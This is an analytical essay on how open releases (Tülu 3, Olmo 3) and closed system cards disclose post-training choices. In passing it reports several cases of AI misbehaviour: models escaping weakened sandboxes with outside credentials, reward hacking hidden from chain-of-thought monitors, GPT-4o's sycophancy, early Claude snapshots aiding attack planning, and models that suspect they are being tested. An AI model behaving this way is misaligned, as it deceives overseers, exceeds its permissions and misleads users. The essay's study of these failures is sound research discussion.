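Cost probably explains why the searches on larger models are narrower. At $2 per processor-hour, the final DPO run would cost $160 for the smaller model (10 hours on 8 processors) and about $2,400 for the larger one (19 hours on 64). For the larger Olmo 3 model, four parallel SFT runs at different learning rates used 36,864 processor-hours, or about $74,000 at the same price.

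Compute also influenced the choice of method. Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes new responses during training and a reward model scores them. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, against 4 hours on one for DPO, or about 14 times as much machine time. The team trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledges that more work might have raised PPO's score. It therefore preferred DPO mostly because it needs less compute, and a developer with more compute could reasonably decide differently.

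### How code changes what the model learns

Even a complete table of settings can leave out a detail that affects the training. During SFT, the program calculates a loss for each token of the response, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. It then has to combine these losses into a single number for the batch. Suppose a batch contains a 100-token response with an average loss of 2.0 per token and a 900-token response with an average loss of 1.0. Counting every token equally gives

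$$\frac{100 \times 2.0 + 900 \times 1.0}{1000} = 1.1$$

Counting each response equally gives

$$\frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} = 1.5$$

Both calculations use the same text but weight its tokens differently. In the first, every token has a weight of 1/1,000. In the second, each token has a weight of 1/200 in the short response and 1/1,800 in the long one, so the short response's tokens count nine times as much.

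Lambert and colleagues found this problem when models trained with their own code did worse than models trained elsewhere. They traced the gap largely to Transformers, a widely used software library. When a batch is too large for a processor's memory, the program handles it in pieces and combines the results. The library weighted tokens equally if both responses in the example were in the same piece, but weighted the responses equally if they were in separate pieces. So if someone with more memory had put two examples in each piece and halved the number of pieces, the batch size would have stayed at 128, but what the model learned most from would have changed.

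The team solved this by summing the losses instead of averaging them, which weights all tokens equally however the program divides the batch. This generally improved scores on early mixtures, but the team also had to adjust the learning rates. If each response had equal weight, the safety prompts would have about 11.8% of the weight in the SFT mixture, probably more than they have now.

The paper explains this in the text, but its table of SFT settings doesn't list the type of loss. A team that published only such a table would have left the detail out, perhaps without realising that it mattered. Readers who have the training code can see how it combines the losses, even if the developers didn't mention it.

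### What the released commands add

The institute (Ai2) also publishes the commands that started the final runs in *Tulu3 Reproduction*, and describes them as "(almost)" exact. Several of the paper's settings differ from those in the commands.

| Setting | In the paper | In the command |
|---|---|---|
| β, 70B RLVR | 0.07 in a caption, 0.7 in the text | 0.07 |
| Warm-up, 70B RLVR | 0.07 in the same caption, 0.1 in the text | 0.1 |
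| Batch size, 70B DPO | Larger than usual in the text, 128 for both sizes in a table | 128 for both sizes |
| Responses, 8B RLVR | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Processors, 8B SFT | 32 | 64 |

The first two rows look like typing errors, one in the caption and one in the text. The error in β could mislead a reader. A correct response with a g of 20 receives a reward of 8.6 when β is 0.07, but would receive −4 if β were 0.7, less than a wrong answer whose probability had not changed. Lambert and colleagues were surprised that the larger model moved so little during RLVR, and suggest that its low learning rate was why. A reader who believed β was 0.7 could instead attribute this to a penalty ten times as strong, but the command rules that out.

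The difference in the number of responses may also matter, although the team kept an earlier checkpoint, so the total is only an upper limit on the run. The paper lists a learning rate that falls linearly, and if it falls over the stated total, that total determines how quickly it falls. After 50,000 responses, the rate would be at half its starting value with a total of 100,000, and at 99.5% with a total of 10 million. The number of processors should hardly affect the model, since the batch size is the same, but it does affect the cost. If the six-hour training time applies to 64 processors, testing six safety shares would cost about $4,600, twice the earlier estimate.

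The paper explains that PPO in the RLVR stage needs a value model, which predicts the reward, and that the team initialized it from a reward model. The description of the final runs doesn't give the reward model's size, but according to the commands, the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter runs both used the 8-billion-parameter reward model and set the weight on its scores to zero.

Published code has errors and gaps of its own. A note on the largest model's RLVR command gives its batch size as 640, but the calculation is for the 70-billion-parameter run, and the command's actual settings multiply to 1,856. The command also loads its starting model from a folder on Ai2's own storage, so outsiders can't run it unchanged. Since the release, Ai2 has rewritten the program that checks whether responses meet the constraints in RLVR prompts, and it tells readers to use the old version to reproduce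 Tülu 3.

Training logs, which record a run step by step, would resolve some of these questions, such as how quickly the smaller model's learning rate fell. Each Tülu 3 command links to its experiment record, but the links are for the institute's staff. Walsh and colleagues released training logs for all three sizes of OLMo 2, along with the code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. They argue that many kinds of research need more than the weights, which are only the end product of a complex process.

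Even an exact command may reveal little about the search that led to it. For Tülu 3.1, a later version of the smaller model, Ai2 published a command with loops that can try several values for the learning rate, β and three other settings. The run's name includes "lr_scan", presumably short for "learning rate scan". But in the published version each loop contains only one value, so readers can repeat the run without learning what else the team tried.

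## What fully open releases still leave out

The Allen Institute could answer some of these questions by publishing more logs. It can't explain how the closed models that generated much of Tülu 3's training data were trained, because only their developers know.

### Closed models as teachers and judges

GPT-4o wrote the responses to the persona prompts for mathematics and instruction following, which make up more than a quarter of the SFT mixture. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python solutions for about 35,000 coding problems. The WildChat responses come from OpenAI's GPT-4. Where an existing dataset had responses from a weaker model, Lambert and colleagues replaced them with responses from GPT-4o, including in WildGuardMix, the source of nearly half the safety prompts.

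The Tülu 3 team decided how many safety prompts to include, but the wording of many refusals and the line between refusing and answering depended on how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o. Readers can download the responses and count the refusals, but they can't find out why GPT-4o declined one borderline request and answered another. The team deleted responses that mentioned other models or their developers, which makes Tülu 3 less likely to claim that OpenAI built it, but this filter doesn't change which requests GPT-4o refused.

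GPT-4o also judged the preference data. It rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the team compared the averages. A response with ratings of 5, 5, 3 and 2 would therefore beat one with 3, 3, 4 and 4, by 3.75 to 3.5, despite its lower ratings for honesty and truthfulness. Readers can object to the equal weights because the team published them, but the standard of honesty behind each rating is harder to examine because it comes from OpenAI's undisclosed post-training.

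The team tested whether the choice of judge mattered. It collected labels from several OpenAI and Llama models, trained a model on each set, and got average scores from 56.6 to 57.3. GPT-4o came first, with the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B close behind. The team chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast for large batches. An open-weight judge would apparently have lowered the average score very little, but averages don't show whether a different judge would have produced a model that refuses different requests or flatters users more.

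Olmo 3 relies more on open-weight teachers. The reasoning in its Think SFT data comes from models that include DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, an earlier model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses for the preference stage and scored open-ended chat answers during reinforcement learning. The institute still used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the Instruct models.

Open-weight teacher models make a recipe easier to extend, because anyone can keep a copy of Qwen3 32B and generate more data with it, whereas OpenAI can withdraw GPT-4o. But DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published their post-training data either, so Olmo 3 inherits their training choices just as Tülu 3 inherited OpenAI's. The team presumably filtered the Olmo 3 data for Chinese political values for this reason, but the filter could only catch what they had thought to look for.

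### What the base model has already seen

Tülu 3 also starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not published. Lambert and colleagues could remove test questions from their own mixture, but they could not check whether Llama had already seen them. When the team left all the mathematics data out of SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 23.5 on MATH, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that score comes from memorized questions rather than mathematical skill.

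Ettinger and colleagues argue that this problem has confused research on RLVR, because the leading open work on it starts from models with undisclosed pretraining data. They cite experiments in which spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right, improved a model as much as true ones. That could happen if the model had already seen the test questions and needed only a little more training to reproduce the answers. They also cite cases in which correcting the prompt template helped more than the reinforcement learning did.

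The developers avoid this obstacle by using their own base model. They applied reinforcement learning directly to it, without SFT or DPO, using prompts they had checked against all its earlier training data. A researcher who doubts a result can repeat that check. The developers also published both their pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens and the 9-trillion-token pool they drew it from, which includes the documents they left out. An outsider could use the pool to test a different selection, at least on a small model.

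Publishing the base data doesn't end the dependence on other developers' models. Reasoning examples like those in the later part of Olmo 3's pretraining usually come from other models, and a reader can inspect every example without learning how developers post-trained the models that wrote them.

### Abandoned work

Lambert and colleagues describe two methods they tried and dropped. In online DPO, the model keeps writing new responses during training and a reward model picks the better ones. This brought little or no gain in mathematics. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge selects the best, and developers use the selected responses for another round of SFT. The improvement was too small to justify the compute. They found that rejection sampling needs a strong judge, and that it worked much better when the judge could also choose the original response.

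The paper's account of failures could save another team weeks, but it is far less detailed than the account of the methods Ai2 adopted, and it doesn't list every run. In the released commands, the starting point for the 405-billion-parameter reinforcement learning run is called "405b_dpo_v4", which suggests at least three earlier versions. Ai2 gives only one DPO command for that size and no SFT command.

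Published costs can leave out abandoned work too. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, including repeated runs at different learning rates. The total mostly reflects the cost of applying the finished recipe and doesn't include the research that produced it.

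The number of discarded runs affects how far a reader should trust a score. If a team trains ten models that differ only by chance and releases the one with the highest score, that score will on average beat the mean of the ten by about 1.5 standard deviations, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. Judging by the spread across the SFT seeds that Lambert and colleagues report, the gap would be about 0.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 points for the 70-billion one. The second figure is very rough, since it rests on three runs, but it is large enough to reverse many of the comparisons in the paper. A full count of runs would therefore be most useful for large models, where each run costs the most and teams have the strongest reason to keep the best result.

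No release includes the internal discussions either, so readers don't learn who objected to a data mixture or what happened when a vibe test and a benchmark gave conflicting results.

### Do the recipes apply to frontier models?

The institute's models are smaller or older than the ones most people use, so their recipes may reveal little about how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model. When they announced Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues claimed that anyone could finetune Llama 3.1 to match the original GPT-4 on the tasks they care about. That claim is substantial but limited, because GPT-4 was already 20 months old and a developer of a general assistant can't choose the tasks.

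The Olmo 3 results are stronger evidence. The table compares the best Olmo 3 model with its predecessor and with the Qwen 3 model of the same size. AIME is a mathematics competition, ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, LiveCodeBench is a coding test, and IFBench is a test of instruction following.

| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
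| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 13.3 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| IFBench | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |

A published recipe can evidently produce a model that scores close to one whose developer keeps its data private. But this result is partly due to Qwen, since the same Qwen model was one of Olmo 3's teachers. The scores can't show how well the recipe would work without a strong teacher, and the developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to use as one.

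There are also reasons to doubt that the details carry over. Tülu 3's own settings and mixtures changed with model size. Recent large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 combine many specialists, a step Tülu 3 lacks. Frontier developers may have data and training environments with no public equivalent.

On balance, the open recipes are better evidence of which decisions a large developer faces than of what it decides. For example, any developer who trains on refusals has to choose how many to use, but we can't infer that a frontier model's SFT data is 12% safety prompts because Tülu 3's is.

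### Attempts to repeat the recipes

Outsiders can run the code. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) applied the institute's SFT and DPO recipe to 75 small base models, changing how it handles sequences and leaving out the reinforcement learning stages. Tülu 3 was built on different base models, so this work doesn't test whether the recipe reproduces the published scores.

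Direct comparisons with the institute's scores are harder to find. In one, an outside team tried to repeat the SFT stage of the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model, and its version scored lower on ZebraLogic than the paper reports. The team had modified the code because the original relies on the institute's internal software for scheduling jobs. It was also unsure which data to use, since the published command listed datasets besides the one released for that model. The modified code, the choice of data or a difference in settings could explain the lower score. The attempt shows that a team can have the data, code and base model and still not know exactly what to run, though one failed attempt is little evidence about the quality of the recipe.

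Ai2's own scores vary with the seed, so requiring a rerun to match the published score exactly would be too strict. Ai2's commands specify seeds for SFT and RLVR but not for DPO. A fairer test would be whether several reruns fall within the range of Ai2's own runs, on each benchmark as well as on average. Ai2 could make this easier by publishing that range for the final model from each stage.

### Research that needed open models

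Even when a training run can't be repeated exactly, open releases allow experiments that closed models rule out. Laubrock tested whether post-training changes what a model represents internally or only how it answers. He showed German texts written by people and by AI models to six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, and asked them which were which. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. On average, post-training made those answers less accurate.

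For two of the models, the developers released a checkpoint after each stage, so Laubrock could trace the change to SFT. He then combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and found the weights responsible were in the early layers. This experiment is impossible with a closed model. In pilot work, GPT-5.4 recognized at most 7% of the chat messages it had written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%, but an outsider can't tell which stage of training, if any, caused this.

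The public record of Laubrock's study is incomplete because he can't share the German texts. He therefore repeated the main analyses with public data, asking models whether negated statements were true. In that test, post-training had the opposite effect and corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Together, the two results don't support a general claim that post-training makes a model's answers more or less faithful to what it represents.

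Open base models also let researchers test whether outsiders can detect undisclosed training data. For *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on more than 2.5 million examples, using SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For each stage, they held back 250 examples in each of four subjects, such as mathematics and coding, and sampled 250 others that they had used. They applied twelve methods designed to distinguish the two groups, mostly from the probabilities that the model gives to each token. If they had used a Llama base model, nobody outside Meta could have ruled out that the held-back examples were in its pretraining data.

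They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training example above a random held-back one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method, Min-K%++, which uses the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, averaged 0.529. The best of nine classifiers that used only the texts, not the model, did about as well, averaging 0.53 for SFT and DPO and 0.52 for reinforcement learning.

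Min-K%++ scores differed by training stage, averaging 0.58 for SFT, 0.52 for DPO and 0.49 for reinforcement learning across the four subjects. With 250 examples in each group, chance typically shifts a single AUC by about 0.03, so the SFT result is probably a real trace, while the other two are hard to distinguish from guessing. Even 0.58 is far too weak to show that a developer trained on a particular text. Zhang and colleagues also find that detection generally gets harder as the training set grows, and that setting an accurate threshold requires known examples from the same source, which outsiders rarely have.

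If these methods do no better on larger models, outsiders can't work out a closed developer's data mixture by querying the finished model, so they have to rely on what the developer discloses.

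## What closed developers' system cards say about post-training

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a system card or similar document with each major model. Outsiders have few other sources on how these companies post-train their models. The documents have become very long, but nearly all of the text is about testing.

Google released two documents about Gemini 4 Argon, its newest large model, in October 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report (*Gemini 4 Argon*). In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the part on model training starts on page 8 and the next topic starts on page 9, so training takes up two pages at most, under 1% of the report. The assessment of a single risk, that the model could manipulate people, takes up about 15 pages.

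Anthropic's cards have similar proportions. The Claude Opus 4.7 card has 232 pages. According to a breakdown by kingjinsight, the introduction takes up four of them and covers crowd workers and the release decision as well as training data. The next part, on catastrophic risks, runs to about 35 pages. In the later Claude Opus 5 card, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on the same page.

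These counts leave out some training decisions that the companies describe among the test results, which are often the most informative ones.

### What the training pages contain

For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic gave the same list for Opus 4.7 and added that other models had generated the synthetic data. After pretraining, the model "underwent substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant whose behavior fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of values. When Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the training section of its system card did not differ meaningfully from the earlier ones.

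Readers can tell from this description that post-training took place and what Anthropic wanted from it, but not which of the data belongs to post-training. Much of the description would also fit Tülu 3, but nobody could use it to rebuild Tülu 3's SFT mixture.

OpenAI's disclosures are about as general. Its GPT-5 system card (2025) lists public internet data, partner data, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. It also describes reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason before answering.

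The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a more useful detail about training. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later to clarify which alignment tests its staff had built after training. One test was a honeypot, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI also explained how this test related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company.

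As with Tülu 3's unseen evaluations, a good score on a test built after training is stronger evidence of how a model performs in new situations, because nobody could have used the test to choose the training data. Anyone who read the Astra card in its first six days had less information about this.

According to thezvi's summary, the Argon model card describes the usual variety of data sources and typical training methods. The safety report lists approaches including dataset filtering, SFT and reinforcement learning. Thezvi would have liked more detail and attributes the vagueness to trade secrets.

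Google's cards for smaller updates often contain less because they refer the reader to an earlier card. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the entries for the training dataset and its processing refer to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, on which the model is based. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) likewise refers to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The company also credits the newer Flash model with "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". If a model builds on an older one and reasons better, the improvement presumably comes from further training, which the older model's card can't describe.

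This happens often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. Developers rarely pretrain a new base model in three weeks, so post-training probably accounts for much of what changed.

Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is a little more specific about post-training. Its stock description lists the data as instructions paired with responses, human preference data and examples of tool use. These are roughly the kinds of data used in Tülu 3, but the card doesn't give the amounts.

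All three companies thus disclose results in great detail. For training settings, they name their methods and categories of data but give no data shares, learning rates or numbers of epochs. They also don't describe any mixtures they rejected, so a reader can't tell what the developers gave up or why.

### Tests that open releases lack

Readers can still learn a great deal from the long evaluations that is not in the Tülu 3 report. Lambert and colleagues measured safety with a handful of prompt sets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers ordinary refusals as well as biological weapons, hacking, simulated covert influence campaigns, and long conversations that gradually become harmful.

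Anthropic includes unflattering results. Tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. In long conversations, its handling of biological weapons improved, while its handling of surveillance and influence operations got worse. Anthropic reports both sides of the trade-off between helping with legitimate requests and refusing malicious ones, which the Manacá team also faced with its refusal data. But the Manacá team also published two earlier mixtures and their scores, so readers could see which other balances had been possible.

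OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also needlessly refuses fewer harmless ones, which it calls a Pareto improvement. A more capable model may well be better at telling the two kinds of request apart. But OpenAI may still have faced a trade-off between the two measures when it trained Astra. A different training mixture might have produced a model with half as many needless refusals as Astra and slightly more unsafe answers, and that would also have been a Pareto improvement over Sol.

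Some tests come close to an ablation of safety training. In its influence campaign tests, Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. This version was more capable at these tasks than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Lambert and colleagues compared models trained with and without safety data on every development test. If Anthropic published the same comparison for Opus 5.5 and its reduced-safety version, outsiders could estimate how much its safety training reduces capability.

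Results can also change sharply between versions without revealing the cause. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
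|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic very probably changed something in training between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. New examples, repaired training environments or a different choice of checkpoint could each produce such a drop, and how well the improvement holds up outside the test would depend on which of these changed.

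That question is harder to answer because the models' output increasingly includes suspicions that they are being tested. Such statements were more frequent in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts and studies of the model's internal workings. Information about training also becomes more valuable to outsiders, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves when observed.

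Users may also mistake a change in the filters for a change in the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, another Claude model writes the reply. Someone who counts Fable's refusals is therefore measuring classifiers and at least two models together, and can't infer much about the share of refusals in the models' training data.

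### Snapshots and principles

Open releases let people download intermediate checkpoints, but their developers seldom run the full range of safety tests on those checkpoints. Anthropic does test its models during training. The Claude Mythos Preview card has a section on these iterative evaluations, and in 2025 the company reported results from several snapshots of Claude Opus 4. Early versions of that model would help plan terrorist attacks if instructed to, and Anthropic describes how later training largely corrected this, a change that the final model's scores alone would not have shown.

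Snapshots also show that the released model may not be the most capable one. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. That version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to a passage thezvi quotes. Safety training might have reduced the ability, or Anthropic might have preferred a checkpoint that was better at other things. By contrast, when Lambert and colleagues passed over their highest-scoring preference mixture, they published the scores and their reason, so readers can evaluate the choice.

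Anthropic says more about how it decides whether to release a model than about how it chooses which version to release. It kept Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much. For Mythos 5.2, it had to decide whether the model could help skilled people create new biological weapons. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model; the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold. Thezvi agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Zbib and colleagues stated their threshold of 90% and showed the trade-offs of a stricter one.

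Closed developers are more open about the principles they want a model to follow. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a long set of rules for how its models should respond. Most of these rules have no counterpart in Tülu 3, where GPT-4o largely determined which requests the model should answer and which it should refuse. Readers can object to a rule in the constitution without knowing how many training examples it produced.

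Published principles also make some test results easier to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticize a rule in the constitution. The rule requires the model to obey certain hard constraints even if it considers them unethical. Because the rule is public, people can judge whether the criticism is reasonable. They still can't tell whether Anthropic's training data encouraged the model to question its rules or the behavior arose unplanned.

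### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's explanation of a mistaken update to GPT-4o is the fullest account a closed developer has given of a post-training decision. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the model had become so agreeable and why the company had released it.

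OpenAI wrote that it finetunes a model on ideal responses from people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose weights shape the model's behavior. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made other changes, including to how it used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

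An invented example shows why the weight matters. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The existing signal gives a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while user ratings predict 5 and 9. If w is the weight on user ratings, the flattering answer earns more when

$$6(1-w) + 9w > 8(1-w) + 5w$$

which happens when w is above one third. With a weight of 20%, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With 40%, it loses by 6.8 to 7.2. OpenAI disclosed that it had added the signal but not the weight, so outsiders can't tell whether a small adjustment would have solved the problem.

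The account of how staff chose to release the model is more complete. It had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so staff had to weigh the testers' impression against the good results. They released the model, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". It promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block future releases, even without a clear metric.

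Ettinger and colleagues used vibe tests for Olmo 3, but they don't describe a case in which staff and benchmarks disagreed about a model. OpenAI disclosed more than they did on that point, and it had a strong reason to, since millions of people had seen the result and wanted an explanation. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it gave no comparable account of the ones that went unnoticed.

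### Errors in Claude's training

Anthropic usually discloses mistakes in the cards themselves. While testing early snapshots of Opus 4, staff realized they had accidentally left out a finetuning dataset intended to stop the model from following harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy it. The omission helps explain the terrorism results. The omission was also an unplanned ablation, but Anthropic made other changes to fix the problem, so the before-and-after results don't isolate the dataset's effect.

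Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a math problem for which the model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but then wrote 48. Anthropic traced this to training that had rewarded 48, a wrong answer. In RLVR, an error in a stored solution can teach the model the same error. This is only one example, but other developers can check for the same problem.

The most precise correction concerns test data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. In the first version, Anthropic wrote that it had trained only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. On 24 November 2025, it corrected this to say that it had mixed the public training and test puzzles and divided them again, so the training data included puzzles from the public test. The original chart had shown scores on that public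 test.

Anthropic replaced the original scores with scores from a semi-private set that the puzzles' makers hold and that it had not trained on. This protects the corrected result quite well. But outsiders could not search Anthropic's training data for the mistake, as they can with Tülu 3's, so they depended on Anthropic to notice and report it.

Incidents can also change a card's conclusions without revealing a training decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company says recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

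### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers have begun to disclose more regularly whether a grader sees a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Many models write out this reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor it for signs of misconduct. The setting matters to outsiders because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning while continuing the misconduct.

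OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Google gives a similar assurance for Argon. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it says it avoids "training directly against our monitors" or using their output as a training signal.

Google supports this policy with an analysis of a small, earlier training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from the safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with a test. During training, features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%, while words about hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to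 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. A small run can't show how strong the effect would be in a model like Argon, but the result is a good reason for the policy.

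Google discloses that it leaves its monitors out of training, gives an alternative and its results, and explains its choice. No incident forced Google to disclose this. The topic is easier to be open about because a rival gains little from the information, and Google wants other developers to leave their monitors out of training too.

A company with the same policy can still break it by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed with Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. It said the error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6. Users had no way to notice this error, unlike the flattery in GPT-4o, so disclosure depended on Anthropic checking its own training code and deciding to publish what it found. Readers of OpenAI's assurance can't verify that OpenAI's code does what the company intends.

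Apart from those about the chain of thought, most of the disclosures followed a failure, and each revealed only the part of the training that had failed. Outsiders rarely hear about reward signals that work, so these cases are a poor guide to ordinary practice. This doesn't make the companies insincere, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing errors that nobody outside would have discovered.

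Information about training can also become useful long after a release. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Google could not have reported this in the card because the benchmark did not exist when the model came out. A public record of how training had treated the model's reasoning would have given researchers somewhere to start looking for the cause.

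### Why companies withhold the recipe

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that year that, in his view, "training data is technology."

Competition is a good reason to withhold a full recipe, because finding the right settings is expensive and a rival who had them could skip the search. Delaying publication would reduce the loss, but by less than the pace of releases suggests, because an old recipe may still reveal much of the current one when each model builds on the last. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold the decisions that most affect users. A rival would gain little from learning what share of the training data was refusals, or that a developer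 had tried and rejected a version with fewer needless refusals.

Companies also worry about copying. Anthropic is concerned about what it calls illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Distillation requires access to the model but not its training recipe. The Tülu 3 team, for example, used responses from GPT-4o without knowing how OpenAI had trained it. Secrecy about training therefore doesn't prevent distillation, but it may make it less effective. Qwen's answers helped Olmo 3 in DPO but not in SFT, so knowledge of methods helps people who train on another model's outputs. This justifies more caution about disclosing methods than about disclosing the purpose or rough proportions of the data.

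In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google gives security as a reason for not disclosing more about its post-training data. An attacker who had every refusal example could look for dangerous requests that the examples don't cover. That is a serious objection to publishing the examples, at least for weapons and hacking, but a much weaker objection to publishing how many there are. Some evidence also suggests that knowing a recipe is of limited help in finding a jailbreak. Chang and colleagues gave small models the same post-training, and the models broke on different jailbreaks. Those models differed before post-training, so the result might not apply to several versions of one company's model.

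Companies seldom mention legal exposure as a reason for secrecy, but their lawyers probably consider it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. A detailed list of data sources can help potential plaintiffs build a case. Most of that risk comes from pretraining, which uses enormous numbers of copyrighted works. Post-training data can raise other problems, such as the lack of consent that led Lambert and colleagues to exclude ShareGPT. Legal exposure can't justify withholding learning rates, reward weights or the reasons for choosing a checkpoint, because these don't reveal copyrighted text.

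A developer could also reply that readers expect the wrong thing from a system card. Google says its cards are meant to give essential information about a model, including "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". That is a fair reason to leave out learning rates, but a weaker reason to leave out a trade-off that affects, say, patients at a hospital that uses the model. Google itself has argued for disclosing more. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), it hoped that more information about the training data would give developers "deeper insights" and help them build more responsible products.

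Confidential disclosure to an auditor would answer several of these objections. The auditor could read the refusal data, count the discarded runs and check that graders never receive the chain of thought, without passing the details to rivals or attackers. Outsiders already get some access. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a company called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But allowing tests is a smaller concession than opening the training records, and a company facing lawsuits may fear that a court could order it to hand over whatever it prepared for an auditor.

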